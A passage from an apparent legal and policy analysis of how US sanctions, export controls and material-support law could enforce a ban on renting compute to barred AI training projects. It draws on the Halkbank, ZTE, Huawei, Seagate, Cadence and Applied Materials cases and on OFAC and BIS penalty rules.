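A Chinese company that designs a chip and has it made in China can still need an American license to sell it if the factory used certain American tools. BIS based its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips on this requirement.

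In 2020, the first Trump administration adopted a version of the foreign direct product rule for certain companies on the Entity List that can cover any type of product, including a car or an old laptop as well as an AI chip. Critics argue that such broad coverage has little to do with national security. A rule limited to AI chips and barred projects would be easier to defend, but it would cover fewer chips as foreign factories replaced American tools.

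### How far do the material-support and sanctions statutes extend?

Section 2339B does not require any of these five links. The U.S. Code gives American courts jurisdiction if any of the following is true:

- The offender is a US national or a lawful permanent resident.
- The offender is stateless and habitually lives in the United States.
- Someone brings the offender into the United States, or officials find the offender there, after the crime, even if all of it happened abroad.
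- At least part of the crime takes place in the United States.
- The crime occurs in, or affects, interstate or foreign commerce.
- The offender aids or conspires with someone whom one of the other grounds covers.

Section 2339B applied only to people "within the United States or subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" until Congress removed those words in 2004. Section 2339A has no list of grounds for jurisdiction like the one in section 2339B, though Doyle thinks it probably applies abroad when the underlying terrorist crime does. If Congress adopted a conduct-based compute offense, it should therefore say that the underlying ban on training also applies abroad.

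IEEPA has a narrower reach abroad than the material-support law. It lets the president restrict dealings by people, or dealings in property, "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". A foreigner can violate it by causing an American to export a forbidden service, but being found in the United States afterward does not by itself bring a foreigner under the law.

Suppose the reseller's director rents Chinese-made chips to the barred project, takes payment in Singapore dollars and flies to Los Angeles a month later. Under a compute law modeled on § 2339B, prosecutors could charge her when she landed, but IEEPA would require the deal to involve some American person, property or service. Even under the § 2339B model, some federal appeals courts ask whether a defendant's connection to the United States is strong enough for the prosecution to be fair. Her lawyers would argue that a Singapore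 company renting out Chinese-made chips has too weak a connection.

### When does a dollar payment create jurisdiction?

Many foreign banks keep dollar accounts, known as correspondent accounts, at American banks. If the shell company pays the reseller's $1 million invoice in dollars, their banks will often settle the payment through these accounts. OFAC can then pursue the foreign customer for causing a violation, as it did in the CSE TransTel case.

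Of the 127 enforcement actions OFAC announced between January 2017 and January 2025, only about a fifth relied wholly or partly on dollar payments, but those produced about 60 percent of the more than $3 billion in penalties and settlements. In one of those cases, a Mumbai tobacco company paid $332,500 over a shipment from India to North Korea. The tobacco never came near the United States, but the customer had paid in dollars.

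In *New Paper on Currency-Based Jurisdiction in U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*, the law professor William Dodge argues that this link is too weak under international law because clearing a payment between two foreigners does not disrupt the American financial system, and so has no substantial effect in the United States. Dodge adds that IEEPA covers only people and property under US jurisdiction, and that courts should read statutes consistently with international law where possible.

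In *Halkbank On Remand*, a lawyer who helped draft the US law on suits against foreign states doubts that American judges would use that principle to weaken sanctions on Iran. The prediction seems sound, since courts have already upheld a conviction based on dollar transfers. Congress could answer Dodge's argument about the president's authority under IEEPA by expressly making dollar payments a basis for jurisdiction in a compute law, but other governments could still object under international law.

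The reseller could avoid this link by billing in Singapore dollars or yuan, so a compute ban that depended on dollar payments would mainly catch suppliers that had not planned ahead. OFAC may also be relying less on dollar payments to establish jurisdiction, since none of its 15 actions between January 2025 and mid-May 2026 relied on them alone.

### What are secondary sanctions?

Under secondary sanctions, foreigners can lose access to the American market for doing business with a sanctioned party, even if that business has no link to the United States. For example, the Treasury can bar American banks from holding correspondent accounts for a foreign bank that has knowingly handled certain Iranian oil payments. The foreign bank may have committed no American crime, but few international banks can do without access to dollars.

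For compute, the equivalent threat would be losing access to American chips, software and cloud services. The Malaysian operator might ignore a fine that no Malaysian court would enforce, but it could not easily replace Nvidia as a supplier. BIS already makes a similar threat when it warns foreign companies that it may add them to the Entity List.

The threat of secondary sanctions is weaker against a supplier that already has all the chips it needs. It would have little effect on a company created for a single 27-day training run, because the company could close before any official added it to a sanctions list. Secondary sanctions also make companies more cautious than the law requires. Banks have sometimes stopped serving whole regions to avoid sanctions risk, and cloud companies might refuse every small AI developer in a country where one barred project had operated.

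### Halkbank

The Halkbank case tested several of these powers against a Turkish state-owned bank. Between 2011 and 2013, the United States tightened sanctions on Iran's oil income. Turkey could still buy Iranian oil and gas, but the money had to stay in Turkish accounts and pay for trade between the two countries. Halkbank held these accounts for Iran's central bank and national oil company.

Reza Zarrab, a Turkish-Iranian businessman, helped Iran get its restricted funds out of Halkbank. The scheme used gold exports and then fake food sales, because the sanctions allowed humanitarian trade. Zarrab's companies turned the proceeds into international payments for Iran, some of them in dollars. Prosecutors accused the bank of secretly transferring $20 billion in restricted funds (Cohen and Ward, 2026, *US Department of Justice formally moves to drop Halkbank case*). Only about $1 billion of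 that allegedly passed through the American financial system.

After his arrest, Zarrab pleaded guilty, admitted paying millions of dollars in bribes and testified against Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a deputy general manager of the bank. A New York jury convicted Atilla on five of six counts, and a judge sentenced him to 32 months in prison.

In *United States v. Atilla* (2020), the Second Circuit upheld the convictions but rejected one of the government's theories. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict Atilla under IEEPA for conspiring to avoid secondary sanctions that the Treasury might impose later. The appeals court held that IEEPA punishes evading prohibitions only if they are already in place, and the Treasury had never barred Halkbank from holding American accounts. The error did not change the outcome because the jury had necessarily found that Atilla conspired to send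 dollar transfers from the United States to Iran.

Prosecutors also had to show that Atilla knew the scheme would use American banks. His job gave him good reason to know how dollar payments worked, and he had told Treasury officials that Halkbank refused dollar transfers involving Iran. He had also lied to OFAC's director about who was receiving the gold.

Those lies supported another charge, conspiracy to defraud the United States. Atilla argued that this crime requires a plan to take property, but the court held that it also covers using deceit to obstruct an agency's lawful work. Prosecutors could use the ruling against a foreign reseller that conspired to mislead BIS about its customer, even if they could not show that the rental itself was illegal.

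Prosecutors charged the bank in October 2019, and it argued that it was immune because it belonged to the Turkish state. In April 2023, the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which protects foreign states from many civil suits, does not apply to criminal cases. The ALI Adviser's *Court rules federal immunity law does not shield Turkish bank* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's warning that, under the bank's view, a purely commercial business owned by a foreign state could commit crimes and face "no criminal accountability at all in U.S. courts".

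The justices sent the case back for a decision on immunity under judge-made law. In *United States v. Zarrab (Turkiye Halk Bankasi)* (2024), the Second Circuit rejected that defense too, finding no absolute immunity for a state-owned company's commercial activities and deferring to the government's decision to prosecute. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in October 2025. A state-owned cloud company that rented chips to a barred project would therefore have a weak claim to immunity.

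The case ended without a trial of the bank. Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026) describes a deferred prosecution agreement that the two sides signed on March 6, 2026. The agreement called for an outside firm to review the bank's compliance program and barred transactions that benefit Iran. Halkbank told investors that it would admit no crime and pay no fines. The firm finished its review in May, and the judge dismissed the charges permanently on June 17.

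The government's reasons were diplomatic. Prosecutors cited Turkey's help in arranging the October 2025 ceasefire in Gaza and the release of hostages, according to Banking Dive. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Acting AG Blanche re Halkbank* (2026), five senators objected that the bank had promised little in exchange for a great deal, since Iranian transactions through the American financial system were already illegal. They also asked whether foreign banks would conclude that they could escape punishment by pleasing the president.

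The case against Halkbank lasted more than six and a half years, while a training run can finish in weeks. The United States had a cooperating insider, a convicted executive and favorable rulings on immunity, but it still dropped the charges when it wanted Turkey's help. A government that hosted a barred project's suppliers might expect to make a similar deal.

### Objections from other countries

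Other governments object that these laws interfere with their sovereignty. Americans might understand this objection better if Malaysia fined an Ohio data center for serving an Ohio developer that only Malaysia had barred. But international law lets a state regulate some foreign conduct that threatens its security, and a project that could endanger people everywhere might qualify. This security argument would be less convincing if Washington offered to lift the ban in return for a trade deal, much as it suspended its Entity List rule on affiliates during a trade truce with China.

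China's foreign ministry attacked American "long-arm jurisdiction" in a February 2023 report. Dodge replies in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* that China applies its own laws abroad on the same grounds.

A more practical problem is that foreign providers may not know about the ban. A small reseller in Singapore may have no American lawyer and no reason to follow changes in American law. American cloud companies could reduce this problem by stating the ban and linking to the official list in every resale contract.

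A supplier may also face conflicting laws. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran unless the European Commission gives permission. It also lets them sue to recover losses the sanctions cause. After the United States reimposed its Iran sanctions in 2018, Telekom Deutschland canceled its contracts with Bank Melli, a sanctioned Iranian bank. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a company can normally cancel without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying the American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason.

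The court also told national judges to consider whether forcing a company to keep a customer would cause the company disproportionate losses. In 2023, the EU's General Court upheld a decision that allowed Clearstream, a German securities company, to obey the American sanctions on Iran. European companies therefore have some room to comply. The statute applies only to the American laws listed in its annex, so an American compute ban would create no conflict unless the EU added the ban to that list.

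China's rules are broader. Since January 2021, its Commerce Ministry has been able to forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 prohibits carrying out or assisting discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organizations, and lets victims sue. It also allows the government to freeze assets and ban dealings. In October 2025, China forbade dealings with five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, because they had assisted a US investigation of China's shipping industry. That November, China suspended the ban for a year.

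If the barred project had its headquarters in Shanghai, a reseller with an office there could face punishment in the United States for serving it and in China for refusing. If Congress excused suppliers that were under a direct foreign order, Beijing could defeat the ban by issuing such orders. It would be better to excuse only a supplier's past conduct and still require American companies to cut off the supplier's access to chips.

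### A crime that many countries share

Most of these conflicts would disappear if Malaysia and Singapore had made the same conduct a crime. The International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1999, is a useful model. It requires each party to punish people who willfully provide or collect funds, directly or indirectly, intending or knowing that someone will use them for terrorism.

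Countries had never agreed on a general definition of terrorism. The convention largely avoided the problem by listing crimes from nine earlier treaties, such as hijacking and hostage-taking, and adding attacks meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government. Section 2339C of the U.S. Code makes this offense a U.S. crime. As under § 2339A, a person can be guilty even if the attack never happens. A compute treaty could define its forbidden act more simply, as a training run above 10²⁴ operations.

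The convention also requires a country that finds a suspect on its territory to extradite her or submit the case to its own prosecutors, even if the crime happened elsewhere. Those prosecutors can still decide that the evidence is too weak. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be criminal in both countries, which is easier to show when they already share an offense. When Canada arrested the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at the request of the United States, for instance, American lawyers had to frame the case as fraud because Canada had no matching sanctions on Iran.

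But drafters could not just copy the convention's wording. It defines "funds" as assets of every kind, but in *Ukraine v. Russia* (2024), the International Court of Justice held that the term covers resources provided for their financial value and excludes the means of committing an attack, such as weapons and training camps. By that reasoning, giving a project chips to train a model would not be providing funds, so a compute treaty would have to name hardware and remote access explicitly.

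The same judgment shows the limits of a duty to prosecute. The court found that Russia had failed to investigate people whom Ukraine accused of financing terrorism, but it ruled seven years after Ukraine filed the case and did not order Russia to pay compensation.

Treaties can also take years to attract members. Before the September 11 attacks in 2001, only four countries had ratified the convention. Seventeen days after the attacks, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required every UN member to criminalize terrorist financing and freeze terrorists' assets. It also required them to stop anyone on their territory from providing terrorists with funds, economic resources or related services. A new committee monitored countries' progress.

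The Security Council could ban the supply of compute in the same way, without waiting for each country to ratify a treaty. But Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, which left governments free to apply it to their domestic opponents. A compute resolution would need to state the training limit and the kinds of supply it covered. Any of the five permanent members could veto it, including China and the United States, where the most advanced developers are.

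### The operator and the reseller under each approach

In the original invented example, the United States can order the American cloud company to cut off access, so it does not need to control the foreign suppliers. The cases are harder when a Malaysian cloud company replaces the American one. The table assumes that Congress has barred supply to the project as broadly as the five links allow, and that the reseller knows who the customer is.

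| Who owns the chips, and how the customer pays | American links to the supply | Would a shared offense apply in Malaysia and Singapore? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company, H100s, US dollars | Nationality, technology and dollars | Yes |
| Malaysian cloud company, H100s, US dollars | Technology and dollars | Yes |
| Malaysian cloud company, H100s, Malaysian ringgit | Technology | Yes |
| Malaysian cloud company, Chinese chips made with American tools, ringgit | Technology, but a weaker link | Yes |
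| Malaysian cloud company, chips made without American technology, ringgit | None, so only secondary sanctions remain | Yes |

A shared offense would matter most for the operator, which knows nothing about the project at first. Suppose American investigators identify the machines on day 10. Under a unilateral law, they could send the operator a warning and threaten its future chip supply, but Malaysian law might still require the operator to keep the machines powered under its contract. Under a shared offense, Malaysian officials could deliver and enforce the warning well before the project passed the 10²⁴ limit on day 27. Singapore's police could also search the reseller's office for messages about its customer, which American agents could not do on their own.

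The shared offense would work only in countries that adopted and enforced it. If Malaysia joined and a neighboring country did not, the project could rent compute in the neighboring country instead. Members could respond by refusing to sell chips to countries outside the treaty, and the foreign direct product rule would let the United States block sales of many chips made abroad as well.

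## What did enforcement against ZTE, Huawei and Seagate achieve?

The United States has used many of these penalties against three large technology companies. ZTE and Huawei are Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment that broke US sanctions on Iran. Seagate is an American company that sold disk drives to Huawei after BIS had restricted those sales. ZTE and Huawei were first accused as suppliers, and the United States later restricted what other companies could supply to them.

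### ZTE's record penalty and the ban that followed

In December 2010, ZTE signed contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars each to build phone networks in Iran. The networks needed American components, which ZTE could not legally send to Iran without a license. It shipped about $32 million worth of them without one between January 2010 and January 2016, according to the US Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*.

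ZTE's managers knew the shipments to Iran were illegal. They first planned to buy the American parts through Beijing 8 Star, a company with no record of buying or shipping anything. In September 2011, four senior managers signed a memo proposing more of these "isolation companies". ZTE stopped sending new American equipment after Reuters reported on its Iranian sales in March 2012, but started again in 2014, while under criminal investigation. It told its own lawyers that the sales had ended, and they unknowingly repeated the lie to investigators. A team of about 13 employees removed the later sales from the company's databases, and ZTE set their email accounts to delete messages every night.

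ZTE began to cooperate after the government threatened its supply of American components. The Commerce Department imposed a cutoff in March 2016, which prompted ZTE to negotiate, according to the Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S*. Temporary licenses kept the parts coming during the talks. ZTE started correcting its false statements on April 6, 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*.

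In March 2017, ZTE agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate IEEPA, obstructing justice and making a false statement. The combined criminal and civil penalty was about $1.19 billion. ZTE had to pay $892 million of this, about 28 times the value of the American goods it had sent to Iran. BIS suspended the other $300 million on condition that ZTE broke no more rules. ZTE also accepted three years of probation, an independent monitor and a suspended seven-year denial order. A denial order bars a company from trading in items covered by the EAR and bars others from supplying the company with those items.

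ZTE told the government in a November 2016 letter that it had disciplined or would discipline employees involved in the violations, and in a July 2017 letter it confirmed that it had punished nine of them. It listed 39 people in the two letters. In February 2018, BIS asked for their current jobs, pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand. All but one of the employees at issue had received their 2016 bonuses.

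ZTE argued that it would never have knowingly risked a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid cutting bonuses. BIS replied that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation. It also reasoned that if $892 million in penalties had not made ZTE truthful, another $300 million was unlikely to reform it. On April 15, 2018, BIS activated the denial order.

In early May, ZTE announced that it had ceased its major operations. President Trump then said he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business, against the advice of American law enforcement and intelligence officials (Thompson Hine 2018). Trump said the ban had caused too many job losses in China.

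In a June 2018 settlement, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, and it would lose the escrowed money if it broke the new terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) order, *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), gave ZTE 60 days to pay and 90 to fund the escrow. ZTE did both within five weeks, and BIS lifted the ban on July 13, 89 days after imposing it.

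ZTE also had to replace its entire board and senior leadership, and accept a new ten-year suspended denial order. A team chosen by BIS and answerable to it would monitor ZTE's compliance for the same ten years, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). Roscoe Howard became the team's leader in August 2018, according to the department's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces Selection of ZTE Special Compliance Coordinator* (2018). BIS had good reason to choose the monitors itself, since ZTE had hidden records from the forensic accountants its own lawyers had hired.

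No ZTE executive appears to have gone to prison over the sales to Iran. The penalties also came too late to stop ZTE from delivering equipment there, including routers, microprocessors and servers.

### Huawei: eight years from charges to verdict

The criminal case against Huawei began in 2018. Prosecutors alleged that the company had misled banks about its relationship with Skycom, a subsidiary operating in Iran, so that the banks would keep handling its money. In December 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States. Prosecutors accused her of misleading HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran.

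Meng fought extradition for almost three years. In September 2021, she acknowledged in a deferred prosecution agreement that she had made untrue statements to HSBC, and she returned to China. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Prosecutors widened the case against Huawei in February 2020, when a Brooklyn grand jury returned a 16-count indictment that added charges of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice. The trade-secret allegations, which were unrelated to Iran, included claims that Huawei had copied source code from Cisco and that a worker had taken part of a T-Mobile testing robot out of a laboratory to photograph and measure it.

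On November 24, 2026, a jury convicted Huawei on 10 of the 12 counts it faced at trial, including bank fraud, wire fraud and sanctions violations, and acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The jury had heard more than 60 prosecution witnesses and 15 defense witnesses (Freifeld, 2026, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*). It also convicted three Huawei subsidiaries, two of them American (US Department of Justice, 2026, *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations*).

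The judge will sentence Huawei in September 2027, and the company's lawyer expects to appeal (Ganglani, 2026, *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*). The penalties could reach billions of dollars (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). But Huawei's revenue was about $126 billion in 2025, so a $2 billion fine would equal less than six days of sales.

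The government restricted Huawei's supplies without waiting for a verdict. In 2019, the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. In 2020, it used the foreign direct product rule to extend the restrictions to certain foreign-made goods, including chips that Huawei designed and TSMC manufactured.

These restrictions hurt Huawei more than the prosecution did. Its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand. It then recovered and moved into AI chips. Its Ascend processors are now China's main alternative to Nvidia's. Ganglani reports that Chinese developers increasingly design models to run on them, although Nvidia's chips are better for training.

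Dexter Tiff Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Ganglani that the sanctions had made the Chinese government more determined to support Huawei. If he is right, the restrictions helped create a competitor to the American suppliers they were meant to protect. But Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company couldn't make enough AI chips to meet demand even within China, and therefore had no plan for a full international expansion. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment probably contributed to this shortage, though nobody can observe how many chips Huawei would have made without them.

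Years of restrictions did not stop Huawei, a large company with government support, from building AI hardware, but they may have limited how much it can sell. Under a compute ban, a barred AI project outside China would have trouble replacing 2,000 Nvidia chips with Huawei's while the shortage lasts.

### Seagate kept selling after its rivals stopped

The 2020 restrictions also applied to disk drives. Seagate's competitors stopped selling drives to Huawei, but Seagate continued. Huawei made Seagate a "Key Strategic Supplier", according to AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei*.

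Seagate sold Huawei more than $1.1 billion of drives between August 2020 and September 2021 (Freifeld, 2023, *Seagate to pay $300 million penalty*). BIS counted 429 violations involving about 7.4 million drives, according to JD Supra.

BIS and Seagate disagreed about how to read the rule's test for factory equipment. BIS said Seagate, which made the drives abroad, had wrongly considered only the last stage of manufacturing instead of the whole process. Seagate's chief executive, Dave Mosley, said the company had believed the sales were legal. This defense could have mattered in a criminal trial, where prosecutors must prove willfulness, but BIS brought a civil case. Seagate's competitors had faced the same rule and stopped selling to Huawei.

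In April 2023, Seagate agreed to a $300 million penalty, then the largest BIS had imposed in a case without a parallel criminal prosecution. The settlement also required several years of audits and included a five-year suspended denial order, according to Simpson Thacher (2023). BIS let Seagate pay in quarterly installments of $15 million over five years. It announced no penalty against any individual.

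The fine was about 27 percent of the sales, or $41 for each drive that sold for roughly $149. BIS said it was twice Seagate's profit on the drives. But the legal maximum was twice the value of the sales, or more than $2.2 billion, and Seagate paid less than a seventh of that.

Huawei had received its drives at least 19 months before BIS acted. By continuing to sell, Seagate alone had weakened a restriction that the rest of the industry obeyed. A single cloud company that misread the law could likewise weaken a ban on serving an AI project, even if most others refused to serve it.

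### Cadence and Applied Materials

Two later cases concerned technology for designing and making chips. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, an American company that sells chip-design software and hardware, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million in total. It had supplied China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015 over supercomputers that the US government believed were used for nuclear weapons work.

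The university had bought the products under an alias, and some employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew this. According to the Justice Department, a sales manager told colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's real name only in Chinese. Screening software that checked only the English name would therefore have missed the university. The manager's instruction resembles the invented sales director's instruction to keep the Shanghai project's name out of the file.

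The Applied Materials case involved a foreign subsidiary rather than an alias. In 2021 and 2022, the company, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, sent machines to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, without the required licenses. The machines were ion implanters, which alter the electrical properties of silicon. BIS had added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020.

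In February 2026, Applied Materials and its subsidiary agreed to pay $252.5 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). The 56 shipments were worth about $126 million, so the penalty was twice their value, the most the law allowed. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* reports that the company must also conduct two audits and faces a denial order if it breaks the terms within three years. BIS settled only with the two companies. The Justice Department closed its investigation without taking action, according to TrendForce.

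SMIC manufactures many of Huawei's advanced chips, so equipment that reaches SMIC can help Huawei make AI processors, and fining Applied Materials does not remove that equipment.

### Penalties compared with sales

The table compares the penalties for ZTE, Seagate and Applied Materials. The ZTE figure is the 2017 penalty without the suspended $300 million. Cadence, which is not in the table, made illegal sales that BIS valued at about $45 million, and agreed to pay about three times that amount.

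| Supplier | Value of illegal supply | Penalty | Penalty divided by supply | Time from last known sale to penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | $32 million | $892 million | 28 | 14 months |
| Seagate | More than $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 | 19 months |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2 | More than three years |

ZTE's ratio is so high partly because the $32 million includes only American parts, not its much larger Iranian contracts, and because its penalty also covered years of lying to investigators. Even so, Seagate paid far less relative to its sales than Applied Materials, although both settled civil cases over shipments to companies on the Entity List.

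The ratio affects whether a fine can deter anyone. Suppose the cloud company in the invented example would make a $3 million profit on its $10 million rental. The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is $20 million, so a company that cared only about money would refuse the rental if it thought the chance of paying that penalty was above 15 percent. A fine at Seagate's rate would be $2.7 million, so the company would come out $300,000 ahead even if it was certain to be caught.

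This calculation leaves out legal costs, audits, damage to the company's reputation and the risk of a denial order. It also assumes that managers weigh the company's profits against its fines, when they may care more about their own bonuses and freedom. At ZTE, employees involved in the violations kept their bonuses even after the guilty plea. Meng is the only executive in the three cases whom American prosecutors are publicly known to have charged over the supply of restricted goods or the related deception of banks, and she was never convicted. The threat of prison will influence the managers of cloud companies only if prosecutors charge managers more often than they did in these cases.

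### Did the fines change anyone's behavior?

The evidence that fines alone change behavior is weak. ZTE sent the July 2017 letter, which gave a false account of employee discipline, four months after agreeing to a then-record penalty. Seagate and Applied Materials had stopped the sales in question long before BIS fined them, so the fines cannot explain why they stopped.

Fines are also supposed to warn other companies. From September 2020 to September 2024, the German technology company Bosch shipped sensors and software to Huawei without the required license, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). The shipments continued for 17 months after BIS announced the Seagate penalty, which was also for supplying Huawei. Bosch may not have realized that the rule covered its products, in which case a larger fine on Seagate would have made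 little difference. A clearer rule or a direct warning might have worked better.

One case does not prove that the Seagate fine failed, because companies that stopped selling to Huawei after reading about the fine would leave no enforcement record. The behavior of Seagate's competitors suggests that many large companies obey a new restriction before anyone has been punished under it. They might do so out of respect for the law, fear of penalties or concern about losing access to American technology, but the public record does not show which.

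### Why a cutoff works differently from a fine

Cutting off a company's supply of components can work even if it deters nobody, because the company can't keep making its products without them. ZTE's main operations stopped within weeks of the April 2018 ban. To have the ban lifted, the company paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its leadership. The threat of a cutoff in 2016 had also led ZTE to negotiate after years of lies.

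The threat of a ban did not stop ZTE from writing its false letter in July 2017, when the suspended denial order was in force. Its managers may have doubted that BIS would carry out the threat, or assumed that nobody would check the bonuses. BIS discovered the falsehood by asking for pay records, so a compute law that relied on suspended bans would also need officials to check what suppliers told them.

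A ban on a large company is also hard to sustain. ZTE's lasted only 89 days before the president's intervention led to a settlement. Wilbur Ross, then the commerce secretary, said the government still had the power to shut ZTE down, according to Bloomberg's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018). But other companies could reasonably conclude from ZTE's case and Halkbank's diplomatic settlement that a supplier with many employees and a powerful government behind it would get a second chance.

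Denying new chips to a cloud company would hurt it more slowly than the ban hurt ZTE, which needed a steady flow of components to make equipment. Losing access would matter most to a fast-growing provider that needed the next generation of chips to keep its customers.

An order to end the barred project's rental does more to prevent a dangerous model than a fine imposed on the supplier two years later. Once the cloud company disables the account, the project loses all 2,000 chips at once and may have to start again unless it has saved its work elsewhere. Huawei, by contrast, kept the 7.4 million drives it had already bought when Seagate stopped selling to it. The fine could still give other suppliers a reason to check their customers.

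### Small and anonymous suppliers

ZTE, Huawei and Seagate were easy to find, and they had a lot to lose because they owned valuable businesses and expected to keep operating for decades. Seagate's installment plan made sense only because BIS expected the company to exist five years later. All three had the staff and money to conduct audits and work with monitors.

The reseller in the invented example might have none of these. If it earned $1 million on the rental, paid the money to its owner and closed, a $20 million civil penalty would recover little, and there would be no company left to monitor. A denial order would name a business that no longer operated. BIS can extend denial orders to related companies, but it has to identify them first, and the owner could register another company in someone else's name.

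ZTE itself tried to use an anonymous supplier of this kind, Beijing 8 Star, which had no real business reputation and which ZTE funded and controlled. Investigators eventually had ZTE to pursue, a large company with records, employees and lawyers. If 8 Star had been working for a barred AI project whose owners were unknown, punishing it would have achieved little.

Violations by large firms may also be easier to detect. There are only three major makers of disk drives, so once Seagate's competitors had stopped selling to Huawei, Seagate was the obvious supplier to investigate. But a barred project could rent compute from many resellers, several of which might use the same cloud company. Known cases involve suppliers that got caught, so officials can't learn from them how many others escaped notice.

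For small suppliers, arresting the people involved is a more credible threat than fining the company, as in the prosecutions of chip brokers described earlier. Courts can also order forfeiture of the proceeds if investigators find them in time. But a foreign director may ignore both threats if she never travels to the United States or a country that would extradite her. The larger company that provides the small supplier's chips is easier to reach, and it can stop the supply without waiting for an arrest.

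## What should compliance programs and self-reporting earn a supplier?

A large cloud company can cut off a barred project faster than any court, but only if its staff notice the project and have a reason to act. US agencies encourage this by reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations and run good compliance programs, the internal systems for preventing and detecting violations.

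### How OFAC and BIS set a penalty

OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines*, an appendix to 31 C.F.R. Part 501, give officials a starting figure known as the base penalty. It depends on whether the company reported the violation itself and whether the case is "egregious", meaning especially serious. According to JD Supra, officials deciding whether a case is egregious give substantial weight to four "general factors":

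- whether the company broke the law willfully or recklessly
- whether it was aware of the conduct
- how much the violation harmed the aims of the sanctions
- the company's own characteristics, such as its size and experience

The first two matter most. OFAC then raises or lowers the base penalty according to factors such as the company's compliance program, its cooperation and what it did to fix the problem.

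The table applies OFAC's method to the ten $1 million invoices in the invented example, using the current statutory sum of $377,700. The last column shows the base penalty under BIS's guidelines if the same $10 million rental had broken the export rules.

| Type of case | OFAC's method for each invoice | OFAC total | BIS total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, company disclosed it | Half the invoice, but no more than $188,850 | $1,888,500 | Up to $5 million |
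| Not egregious, not disclosed | A schedule amount, here $377,700 | $3,777,000 | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious, company disclosed it | Half the statutory maximum | $10 million | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious, not disclosed | The statutory maximum, here $2 million | $20 million | Up to $20 million |

The schedule amount rises in steps with the value of the transaction, reaching $377,700 for transactions of $200,000 or more. If OFAC treated the rental as one $10 million transaction instead of ten smaller ones, the egregious totals would stay the same, but the two non-egregious totals would fall to $377,700 and $188,850. How often a supplier bills could therefore change its fine tenfold. A compute law could avoid this by basing the fine on the value of the whole rental.

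BIS had similar caps until September 2024. Under them, according to BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), a company that disclosed a non-egregious violation worth $100 million would have faced a base penalty of at most $125,000. BIS thought such sums were too small to deter violations or persuade companies to invest in compliance, so it removed the caps. BIS's current *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* generally values a lease of American goods at the lease price. If BIS treated the rental as a lease, it would start from the $10 million price, not the chips' $60 million value.

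### When does it pay to report?

Disclosure halves the base penalty in every row of OFAC's table. A company that cared only about the fine would therefore report a violation only if it thought officials had more than a 50 percent chance of finding it anyway. A cloud company whose customer is hiding behind a reseller might reasonably think the chance is lower than that.

The calculation changes if hiding the violation would make the case egregious. The cloud company would then face a base penalty of about $1.9 million if it reported and $20 million if it stayed silent and officials found out. Reporting would be cheaper on average if the chance of discovery was above about 9 percent. BIS moved in this direction in 2024, when it began treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. A company that stays silent therefore loses the discount and may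 also pay more than the usual penalty.

BIS also made it easier to report small mistakes. A company can briefly describe its minor or technical violations in one quarterly report, which BIS generally closes within 60 days with a warning letter or no action. A similar process would suit a cloud company that finds it has rented a few chips to a barred project, since a single report would take little work and might help officials connect several small accounts.

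OFAC (2017) does not count answers to a subpoena or information in a license application as voluntary reports. A report also earns the company no credit if an employee makes it without senior managers' approval. This last rule could work badly for compute, because an analyst whose manager told her to drop a matter may be the only person willing to report it. A compute law could protect her from dismissal and give the company partial credit if it then cooperated.

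### The Justice Department's offer

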